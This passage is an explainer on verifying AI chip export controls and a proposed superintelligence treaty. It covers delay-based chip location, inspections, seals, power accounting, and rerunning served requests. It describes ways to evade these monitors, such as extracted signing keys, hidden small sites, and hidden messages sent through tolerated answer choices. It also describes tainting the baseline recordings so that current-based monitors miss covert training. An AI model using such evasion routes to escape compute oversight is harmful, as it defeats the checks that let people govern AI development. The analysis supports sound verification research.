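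The requirement also seems to leave out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. Knowing a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without importing it. BIS issued rules against such rentals in November. The rules also require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Nvidia said it would apply the rules on remote access worldwide.

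### Locating a chip by delay

A signal takes time to travel, so a quick reply has to come from nearby. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that relies on "landmark servers", which are trusted machines in known places. A check has three steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
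3. The server confirms the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200 × t km in total, half of it on the way out. The chip is therefore at most

100 × t km

from the server. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city gets the chip's reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within 400 km of the server. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, would take at least 37 milliseconds.

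Real replies are slower than this minimum because cables take detours, networks get busy and the chip needs time to sign. If a chip is 300 km from the server, but the cable is 450 km long and signing takes 3 milliseconds, the round trip takes 7.5 milliseconds. The server can then conclude only that the chip is within 750 km. The operator can add delay but cannot remove any, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one could come from a chip in China or from one with a poor connection in Kuala Lumpur.

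The method usually gives only a rough location. Tim Fist, a former engineer whom TechSpot cites, expects it to identify the country, though even that is difficult near borders. Bangkok is a little over 800 km from the nearest part of China, in southern Yunnan province, so a server in Bangkok must receive the chip's reply within 8 milliseconds to rule China out. Placing servers close to the data centers helps. Using several servers also helps, because the chip must be within range of every server that gets a fast reply.

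The figure of 200 km per millisecond also assumes the signal travels through fiber. Radio signals in air travel about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of radio links could send a reply faster than fiber allows. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed and conclude from a 10-millisecond reply that the chip is within 1,500 km.

The chip has to sign its replies because otherwise an operator could place an ordinary computer next to the landmark server to reply in place of a chip in Shanghai. The signature requirement forces that computer to forward each random number to Shanghai and wait for the signed reply, which takes too long. But if someone extracts the chip's private key, the nearby computer can sign the replies itself, and the chip could be anywhere. A smuggler would need the key of every diverted chip, which is a lot of work unless one flaw exposes the keys of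 a whole generation of chips.

Nvidia runs the landmark servers that TRT World describes, but it earns money from the customers it is checking. BIS could run some servers of its own and compare the results.

A chip without power cannot respond. Avellar points out that the method therefore reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is probably when they are easiest to redirect. A chip that has never responded could be in a crate, idle until a building gets electricity, or already in China. One remedy would be to require a first response within, say, 90 days of delivery and to send an inspector if none arrives.

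### Inspections in person and by video

An on-site inspector can find chips that are switched off. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too expensive to be routine, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. In a video inspection, an auditor watches remotely while staff walk through the data center with a camera. This is cheaper but easier to fake, since an operator could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

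| | On-site inspection | Video inspection | Delay measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, mostly labor and travel | Lower | Relatively low, because newer chips can already sign messages |
| Reliability | High, if the inspector sees every room | Lower, because operators can stage or generate video | High for a fast reply, as long as the key is secret |
| Chips without power | Can find them | Can show them if staff cooperate | Misses them |
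| Timing | The day of the visit | The day of the call | Nearly continuous |

Combining a video inspection with signed replies from the chips could make it harder to fake. The auditor could pick a server at random, ask staff to unplug it on camera, and check that the replies from its chips stop. An operator with a fake video would then have to control the real chips at the same moment.

Avellar suggests using delay measurements first and sending inspectors or requesting video when something looks wrong. This seems sensible, given how few inspections BIS can afford. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar thinks would not be quite enough. Independent auditors could do some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. For now, Nvidia would carry out many of the visits, although it has a commercial interest in finding that its customers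 are honest.

### Chips that turned up in China

The best public evidence of diversion has come from paperwork and published models, not from tracking. In November 2026, Bloomberg found Chinese loan filings that listed Nvidia's Blackwell systems as collateral, according to Berlinski's *The Serial Number*. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips for a loan of about $14 million and put the rack's serial number on the application. A year earlier, another company had pledged an older Blackwell system for about $13.5 million. Both systems were in the same Shanghai data center, and exporting either to China without a license would be illegal.

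The manufacturer's records supported the serial number on the loan application, which could have been false. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Gigabyte, which makes servers, confirmed it had first shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia but did not name the customer. Malaysia's trade minister has since urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs there.

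An inspector who visited the Malaysian customer with a list of serial numbers would have noticed that the servers were gone. Delay measurements might have shown only that the servers never replied. Fleet Intelligence would have covered them only if the customer had installed it.

The other evidence comes from a study that the American researcher Will Depue published on November 12, described by Fakti.bg. Depue looked for traces in published model weights of the hardware that developers had used to create them. The method depends on how a model begins:

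1. Before training, the developer fills the model with pseudorandom numbers. A program computes them from a starting value, so the same starting value always produces the same numbers.
2. The GPU divides this work among its computing blocks. Different types of GPU have different numbers of blocks, which changes where each number ends up in the model.
3. Training changes the weights, but part of the original pattern may survive.
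4. An investigator generates the numbers again for many starting values and types of GPU, then looks for a match in the published weights.

Depue searched about six trillion combinations and concluded that six models from four Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group) had begun on Blackwell chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he reproduced 445 complete rows of the initial weights, bit for bit, on a Blackwell B300. The same test failed on an older H100. He also reproduced saved initial values of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a rented Blackwell system.

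Depue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had announced what hardware they used, and it gave the right answer every time. This is encouraging, but a method that was wrong about one model in ten would still get 24 right in a row about 8% of the time. The exact matches are stronger evidence, because even six trillion attempts would almost never produce hundreds of matching rows by chance.

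The study does not show that anyone smuggled chips. The weights do not show where a chip was, and the companies may have rented Blackwell chips legally in another country. The method also identifies only the hardware that generated the initial numbers, and the company may have used different hardware for the rest of training. The method requires published weights, and a developer who knows about it could presumably generate the initial numbers on another chip. Other researchers would also need to reproduce the findings.

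Depue estimates that the five main training runs used about 12,000 Blackwell GPUs in total. At his approximate price of $70,000 each, those GPUs would cost $840 million. But these figures depend on guesses about how long training took and how efficiently it ran.

Fakti.bg also reports that Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement and planning documents and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (about $3.2 billion) that depended on Nvidia technology. The documents suggest that demand is large, although a plan to use a chip doesn't prove that it arrived.

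According to Infobae, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in early October, before these findings, that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. That claim is hard to assess because the number of cases found is a poor guide to how many remain hidden. Some restricted chips did reach China, but the evidence so far does not show how many.

### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

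In November 2025, the US approved exports of Blackwell chips to two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. According to IBS Electronics' *U.S. clears export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips*, both companies must meet security and reporting requirements that BIS monitors. The safeguards are meant to prevent re-export, resale and indirect access by unauthorized users. The published conditions don't specify how often the companies must report or whether inspectors may visit without notice.

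Delay measurement would work quite well for checking the ban on re-export to China. The nearest part of China is roughly 2,400 km from Abu Dhabi, so if a chip replied to a server in Abu Dhabi in less than 20 milliseconds, it could not be in China. But delay measurement could not check the condition on indirect access, since someone in Shanghai could remotely use a chip that never left Abu Dhabi.

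The US can also relax its conditions. In July 2026, BIS (2026) announced that it would upgrade the Emirates' status under its export rules, which makes the government and approved companies there eligible for easier terms. It is unclear whether this affected G42's chips.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. A week before the vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

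On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this bill has passed every year for half a century, but Congress still had to vote on it. Her sources said the act had changed very little in negotiations.

The details below come from the version in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated June 28, so the final law may differ. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. Commerce could accept any of these:

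- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements from a reliable company that it can account for all its chips
- delay-based location checks through a trusted landmark server
- another method that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" come from people, not chips. A US company that relied on them would also have to certify that it kept secure control of the chips throughout.

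The deadlines run from the day the act becomes law:

| Deadline | Commerce Department's task |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| One year | Issue the final rules and start requiring a mechanism |
| Two years | Report on possible improvements, then again each year for three years |

If the president signs the bill in December 2026, exporters may not have to comply until December 2027. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original bill allowed only 180 days. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare. This criticism is fair, but Commerce could fix the problem by requiring surprise visits in its rules.

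The June text also leaves other important choices to Commerce. The March version that Rehman quotes required companies to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's status, but the June version only lets Commerce demand such reports. Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but does not have to. After consulting other departments, it may also waive the requirements if it meets several conditions, including finding that they unduly burden US competitiveness. It must give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver and a detailed justification.

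This discretion matters because the Trump administration is divided. Business Today reports that Trump ordered a crackdown in November on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposed it. A commerce secretary who dislikes strict enforcement could choose the weakest permitted mechanism and still meet every deadline.

### Tracking a chip and switching it off

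The act would help BIS find a diverted chip, but the chip would keep working. The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a "geofencing" mechanism that limits where a chip works, or physical changes to the hardware for location checks.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). He now backs the Chip Security Act, but next year he plans to propose operating licenses for advanced chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the US to tag every exported chip so that officials can tell which country it goes to.

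Nvidia has opposed remote disabling. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

The company's position on tracking has changed more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, it used to emphasize that it does not install "secret tracking devices". In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's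 Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's November announcement makes it hard to claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for country-level location.

Nvidia's security argument is much stronger against a kill switch, which an attacker could take over and use to shut down a hospital's or a bank's computing, than against location checks. An attacker who read the location data would learn roughly where a data center is, which is rarely a secret.

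China's main cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the US back-door access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this, TRT World reports. Because the Fleet Intelligence program is open source, Chinese engineers can check what it reads and sends. But they can't inspect the chip's built-in software in the same way, and a later update could add new functions.

The suspicion is also understandable given what some members of Congress have proposed. Foster's 2025 plan would have combined tracking with a way to stop chips from starting, so a Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that accepting tracking would make the startup block easier to impose. A written guarantee from Nvidia would not remove that worry, because Congress could later require the company to break its promise.

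## A proposed treaty that gathers AI chips into inspected sites

The checks on exported chips leave each chip with its buyer and try to establish where it is. A more drastic approach is to move the chips to places where inspectors can watch them. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, published a draft treaty that would do this worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to do it safely. The four researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

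### Which chips would move, and who would inspect them

The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Any group of chips in one building or network that totals more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a site declared to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

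The number 16 comes from the draft's limits on training. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of arithmetic) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The paper estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

Many chips would stay where they are. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually become a monitored site by adding cameras and guards. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move them into larger buildings, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The treaty text gives states 120 days to gather all covered chips. An appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100, which seems more realistic.

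The technical body would coordinate inspections, and the United States and China would also run their own, with access to everything the body collects. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. If the body decides that its methods cannot rule out forbidden training, the chips would have to stay powered off and monitored, so owners would lose the use of their chips when verification tools are too weak.

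The rule is weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Both must also agree to any "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The draft does not require a member to abstain when its own chips are at issue, so China could apparently block an order to switch off Chinese chips, and the United States could block a visit to a suspected site in Nevada. A veto would be a warning to other states, and the draft allows them to respond with penalties. But inspections in these two countries would depend on their continuing consent, much as in a voluntary arrangement.

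### Placing chips in such a site by choice

A company or state could put chips in an inspected site without any treaty. Inspectors could count and seal those chips, and confirm that they were off, as well as they could under the draft treaty, but they would know much less about the holder's other chips.

Suppose a company with 100,000 chips places 20,000 in a site and promises to leave them off. Inspectors can confirm that all 20,000 are idle, but the company could rent 20,000 chips from a cloud provider and have as much computing power as before. The promise would be more effective if the company agreed to limit its total computing power and let auditors read its purchase and rental records.

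The MIRI paper rejects voluntary submission for a similar reason. It predicts that some holders would refuse and that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also says that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

Leaving voluntary custody would also be much easier than leaving the treaty. The draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand its covered chips over to approved control or make them permanently inoperable. A voluntary holder would presumably take its chips back in working order. If they were in its own building, the breakout time would be the time needed to break the seals and restart the servers, probably a few days. Keeping the chips in someone else's building would help. MIRI mentions a stronger version for states, moving important AI infrastructure to third countries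 that could confiscate it if a state withdrew.

A voluntary site could still be a useful trial. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which reviews three types of nuclear agreement, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. A site with a few thousand chips would give inspectors practice and expose problems while the stakes were low. Governments could offer owners payments or cheap electricity to take part, incentives that the MIRI proposal suggests for early movers under the treaty.

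### Counting and sealing the chips

Custody would begin with a declaration, for which the draft requires a register of each covered cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected. States must update the register at least every 90 days.

Inspectors would then check the register against what is in the building. Avellar describes how this could work for exported chips. Inspectors receive the inventory, a map of the racks and the shipping logs, and then check the serial numbers of a random sample. They also test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering, since anyone can move a sticker from a real chip to a dummy. A chip's signing key is much harder to move, so if the chips are to be switched off, inspectors should have each one sign a random number first.

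Suppose 100 of 100,000 declared chips (0.1%) are missing. Inspectors need about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of detecting this, by the sampling rule in the first section. At two minutes each, the checks would take five inspectors two and a half working days.

Inspectors could also spread the work over several visits. With 1,000 checks at each monthly visit, they would have a 63% chance of finding a missing chip on any one visit and a 95% chance over three, as long as the chips stay missing. By the MIRI paper's figures, 100 H100s would need about 117 days to reach the treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would probably notice the loss first, though newer chips would reach the limit sooner.

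These numbers assume that the missing chips are scattered at random. H100s usually come in servers of eight, and a holder would probably remove whole servers. Checking all eight chips in a server would then reveal hardly more than checking one, so the inspectors should spread their 3,000 checks over 3,000 servers.

Seals would reduce the work. If inspectors count the chips in a rack and put a numbered seal on its door, an intact seal later indicates that nobody has opened the door. At 72 chips per rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,390 racks, and inspectors could check every seal in less time than it would take to check 3,000 chips.

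Repairs make this harder. If 5% of the chips failed each year, staff would replace about 14 a day and break seals each time. They might also report working chips as broken to take them away. The draft guards against this by counting a broken chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. Chips that stay off need few repairs, so seals suit them best.

The cameras and perimeter controls that Scher and Thiergart recommend would monitor the sites between inspections. The cameras would mainly need to watch the racks and exits. Under the draft, owners must announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval, so footage of someone carrying out a server unannounced would be evidence of a violation even if nobody knew where the server went. Nuclear inspectors use a similar combination of seals, cameras and repeat visits.

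### What electricity use can reveal

Inspectors could also compare the electricity a site uses with the amount its declared chips should need, which is called power accounting. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and its server and cooling need more, so assume one kilowatt per running chip. A site with 100,000 running chips then uses 100 megawatts. If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 1%, the number of extra chips that could run unnoticed is

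0.01 × 100,000 kW ÷ 1 kW per chip = 1,000.

A thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. An error of 1% is optimistic, because cooling takes more power on hot days and chips draw less while they wait for data.

A meter on every rack would help if the meters' errors were independent. Suppose 1,000 racks draw 100 kilowatts each, and each reading is typically off by 1%, or one kilowatt. Some readings would be too high and others too low, so the total would typically be off by only about √1,000, or 32, kilowatts, which is enough to power about 32 chips. But if every meter came from the same factory and read 1% low, the total would again be off by 1,000 kilowatts. Inspectors could reduce this risk by using meters from two manufacturers and comparing their readings.

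Even with perfect meters, an operator could idle 1,000 declared chips and run 1,000 undeclared ones in their place without changing the total. Meters also register nothing from chips that are off. If 5,000 declared chips were off, the readings would be the same whether the chips were in their racks or had been taken off-site, so inspectors still have to count them.

Power accounting works much better for confirming that all the chips at a site are off. If such a site uses 500 kilowatts for lights and security systems, switching on 1,000 chips would triple its consumption.

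### Looking for undeclared chips

Counts, seals and meters only cover sites that inspectors know about. To look for others, inspectors could start with production and sales records. Manufacturers, distributors and server makers know roughly how many chips they shipped and to whom. Inspectors would add up the chips a country received, subtract those it has declared, exported or certifiably destroyed, and seek an explanation for any that remain.

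*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments could demand better records, but a 1% error in the worldwide total would still be about 200,000 chips. Smuggling makes national totals less reliable, because sales records would place smuggled chips in the wrong country. The MIRI paper estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

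New chips are easier to track. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The draft would have inspectors follow each chip from the factory through testing, packaging and shipping to its installation in a declared site. Every chip would have to be accounted for at each handover. For example, a packaging plant that receives 10,000 chips, ships 9,700 and documents 250 as scrap would have to explain the other 50. Any factory where such tracking was impossible would have to stop production.

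If this worked, hidden sites could get no new chips, and the search would be needed only once, at the start of the treaty. But the draft also bans research into better chips, so chips that were already hidden would become outdated more slowly than chips do today.

Intelligence agencies would search for the hidden sites, and their chances depend mainly on size. The table combines the MIRI authors' training times with the physical signs that they and Koopmanschap and Barten describe:

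| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Under 3 hours | Very large building and power lines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Cooling equipment too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

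Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit of satellite searches at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a single experiment, in which a program that searches satellite images for data centers found every one above 10 megawatts but none below. They note that intelligence agencies may do better. But the limit applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide, and they think a state could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

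The draft's ban starts at 16 chips, but a satellite could find only much larger sites. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the main training rule in less than two weeks while looking like a hotel from above.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts is noticeable, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants have such loads too. The MIRI paper suggests sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has turned it into a data center. This might be feasible for smelters, but not for the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much power as 100 chips.

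Whistleblowers may be the best hope for finding smaller sites. The draft treaty would void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations and require states to offer asylum to informants and their families. A secret data center needs builders, electricians and technicians as well as AI researchers, any of whom could report it, but a smaller site employs fewer of them.

### What earlier proposals leave out

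*How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's draft and the reports by Baker, Harack, and Scher and Thiergart that earlier sections drew on. Another of the eight, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), describes ten ways to detect unauthorized training or data centers, and ways to evade each.

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures by whether they are meant to stop violations at monitored sites, bring new chips into those sites, or find hidden chips. The proposals concentrate on monitored sites. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but only five protect whistleblowers and only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. Two of the eight have no measures for finding hidden sites. Only MIRI's draft requires owners to gather their chips.

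Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitored sites to be manageable because, as a last resort, inspectors can have the power cut to the whole building. They also think governments can track new chips as long as so few factories make them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Still, they don't recommend that researchers concentrate on that search, because progress may be harder there than on the other two problems.

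The paper considers only technical feasibility. It assumes that each state enforces the rules at home and leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so it does not address the veto problem in MIRI's draft.

Of the four proposals in the comparison that set a training limit, MIRI's is the strictest. The others ban training above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. With 10,000 hidden H100s, a cheater would exceed MIRI's limit in 28 hours but would need more than three years to exceed 10^27 FLOP. A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, though it also permits training much more capable models.

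The MIRI draft sets a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because algorithms keep improving. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 41. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, and this ban may be its most controversial part.

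### How the authors defend the plan

The MIRI researchers write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that this risk is unacceptable by the standards of any other industry. They want a worldwide halt because others would continue if only careful developers stopped. They believe that rival states would accept a halt only if each could check that the others were complying.

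Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen breakout time to perhaps a decade or more. The plan instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI models, and relies on inspectors to notice a breakout and on governments to respond. The paper also lists the plan's drawbacks, which include forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and possibly leaking secrets to foreign inspectors. Someone who puts the risk of extinction far below 10% could reasonably conclude that the plan's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

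Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western scholars, are more cautious. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on November 24, explores "the possibilities and limits" of cooperation between the two countries. They think verification could help each country make safety commitments with more confidence that the other is keeping its own. They want to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and they discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Having inspectors count chips would presumably be a form of oversight.

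Shih and colleagues say that the available methods vary in maturity, and that more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry are needed before the two countries can agree on arrangements. They also stress that both sides must be able to trust how the tools are developed. These recommendations are compatible with the early stages of MIRI's plan, which begin with joint declarations, limited disclosure and research on verification, but they fall far short of moving the world's chips within 120 days.

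### Objections about immature tools and rival states

Many of the tools are immature. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they survey need years of research. The MIRI authors expect chips secure enough to monitor remotely to take two to five years to develop. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, a post from a company that builds verification tools, lists supporting technologies that some schemes still need, including network taps (devices that copy data traffic), power monitors and proofs of secure erasure.

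The usual reply is that people can do much of the verification. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who examined hardware by hand and questioned staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Scher and Thiergart also think that physical access can often replace missing technology. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* concludes that the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, but only if governments prepare. The preparations include a secure, affordable way to check hardware without exposing private information.

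This reply is convincing for declared chips. Inspectors could start counting them immediately, and could have them switched off if they couldn't tell what the chips were doing. The reply is weak for undeclared chips, because inspectors have to know where a building is before they can examine it.

The other common objection is that a slowdown would let a rival take the lead. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition between the United States and China makes any talks on AI safety vulnerable to concerns about access and verification. Supporters of a slowdown reply that both countries would stop together. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that safety research mainly lacks time, which the two countries can help provide.

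People also disagree about how close China is to catching up with the United States. The blog post *America First* claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If they are right, the United States would need China to take part in any longer pause.

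Verification could answer this objection without finding every chip. Crossing the 10^24 FLOP limit would break the treaty but would not put a country ahead, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation. A state that secretly ran 10,000 H100s would need more than three years for a run of 10^27 FLOP. To take a large lead sooner, it would need a much bigger site or much better algorithms. Satellites and informants are more likely to reveal a bigger site, but a few researchers might develop better algorithms in secret without a large site.

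## Checking what running chips are used for

Inspectors have little left to check when all the chips at a site are off, but they need to know what the owner is doing with any chips that stay on. For example, a company might promise to freeze a model but keep serving it to users. Inspectors would then need to confirm that users still get the same model and that nobody is training a copy. They have a workable way to check what users get, but ruling out hidden training is much harder.

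Much of the research on such checks goes back to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they hold in memory, and the developer would keep records of its training. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips and compare them with the records.

Two companies are building prototypes. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, that taps network traffic and reruns part of the work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a system for 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. Neither account includes test results.

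### Rerunning a sample of the work

Amodo's approach is recomputation. For a frozen model, it could work like this:

1. The operator records every request, including the prompt, the answer and the random numbers that the software used to pick each token (a word or piece of a word).
2. It combines the records into a single hash, such as the root of a Merkle tree, and sends the hash to the verifier.
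3. The verifier picks some requests at random.
4. A machine that the verifier trusts loads the frozen weights and runs those requests again.
5. The verifier compares the new answers with the recorded ones.

The operator has to send the hash before the verifier picks which requests to check. Otherwise, the operator could prepare honest records for only those requests.

Recomputing answers would expose a company that secretly trained the model further and served the new version under the old name, because many of the answers would differ. If one request in 1,000 came from the wrong model and its answer differed noticeably, 3,000 reruns would have a 95% chance of including at least one such request. A data center that answers ten million requests a day would need to rerun 0.03% of a day's requests.

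Training is also hard to disguise as serving. A frozen model's answer depends only on the frozen weights and the prompt, and even a million-token prompt is only about four megabytes. A step in the middle of a training run depends on weights that all the earlier steps have changed, and a large model's weights take up terabytes. If the verifier requires the operator to reproduce every output from the frozen weights and a short input, a training step will fail this check.

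Small rounding differences make the comparison harder, as they did for retired models. Amodo uses DiFR, a method that allows for these differences when comparing answers. But any tolerance lets the operator choose among acceptable answers, and it can use those choices to send hidden messages. Suppose a data center produces a million tokens a second, and for one token in 100 the operator can choose between two acceptable options. It can then smuggle out 10,000 bits a second, or about 108 megabytes a day. At that rate, sending two terabytes of weights would take about 50 years, but the operator could send the text of roughly 200 books each day.

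*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes a way to remove the tolerance. Much of the rounding depends on how many requests the chip handles at once, so the operator records that number each time it runs the model. The rerun can then match the original to the last bit, and the comparison becomes pass or fail. According to the paper, the overhead is negligible because the operator stores only one more whole number per run.

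### Work that is missing from the record

Reruns test only the work the operator recorded. A company with 100,000 H100s could serve the frozen model honestly on 95,000 of them, pass every rerun, and train a copy on the other 5,000 without recording the training. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, 5,000 H100s would reach its training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 56 hours. Lightly retraining an existing model would take much less time.

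The verifier therefore has to account for the chips' time as well. It can estimate how much computing the recorded requests needed and compare that with what the chips could have done. But chips are rarely fully busy, and Baker and colleagues list estimating how busy they should be as an unsolved problem. Power accounting, covered in the previous section, also leaves a wide margin for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates a worst-case bound on that work. The bound becomes about 20 times tighter if the verifier can impose every restriction the paper considers, but a power meter alone does not impose them.

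The pattern of a chip's current reveals more than the total. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 hosted by Amodo, with a probe clamped to the chip's power supply. The probe recorded the current during permitted activity, when the chip was reading prompts, generating answers or sitting idle. A program built a statistical model of these recordings, without needing examples of AI training, and raised an alarm whenever the current departed from the model.

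On the test day, Kimpson scored the monitor on 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, hidden between stretches of ordinary serving. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if this rate held, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need an automatic way to sort them.

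The main weakness is that permitted work has to be recorded on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed training that ran side by side with serving, and nothing indicated that it had failed. It still caught undisguised training, so a test with known training would not have revealed the problem. Enough training in the separate recordings used to build the statistical model also made the monitor miss hidden training without warning. Inspectors would have to make sure the operator ran nothing else during all of these recordings, which is the same problem they were trying to solve, although for a limited time.

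The experiment also used a small model, with 168 million parameters, and an operator that did not adapt its tricks to the monitor. The results are encouraging evidence that the method can work, but a well-funded cheater would be a much harder test.

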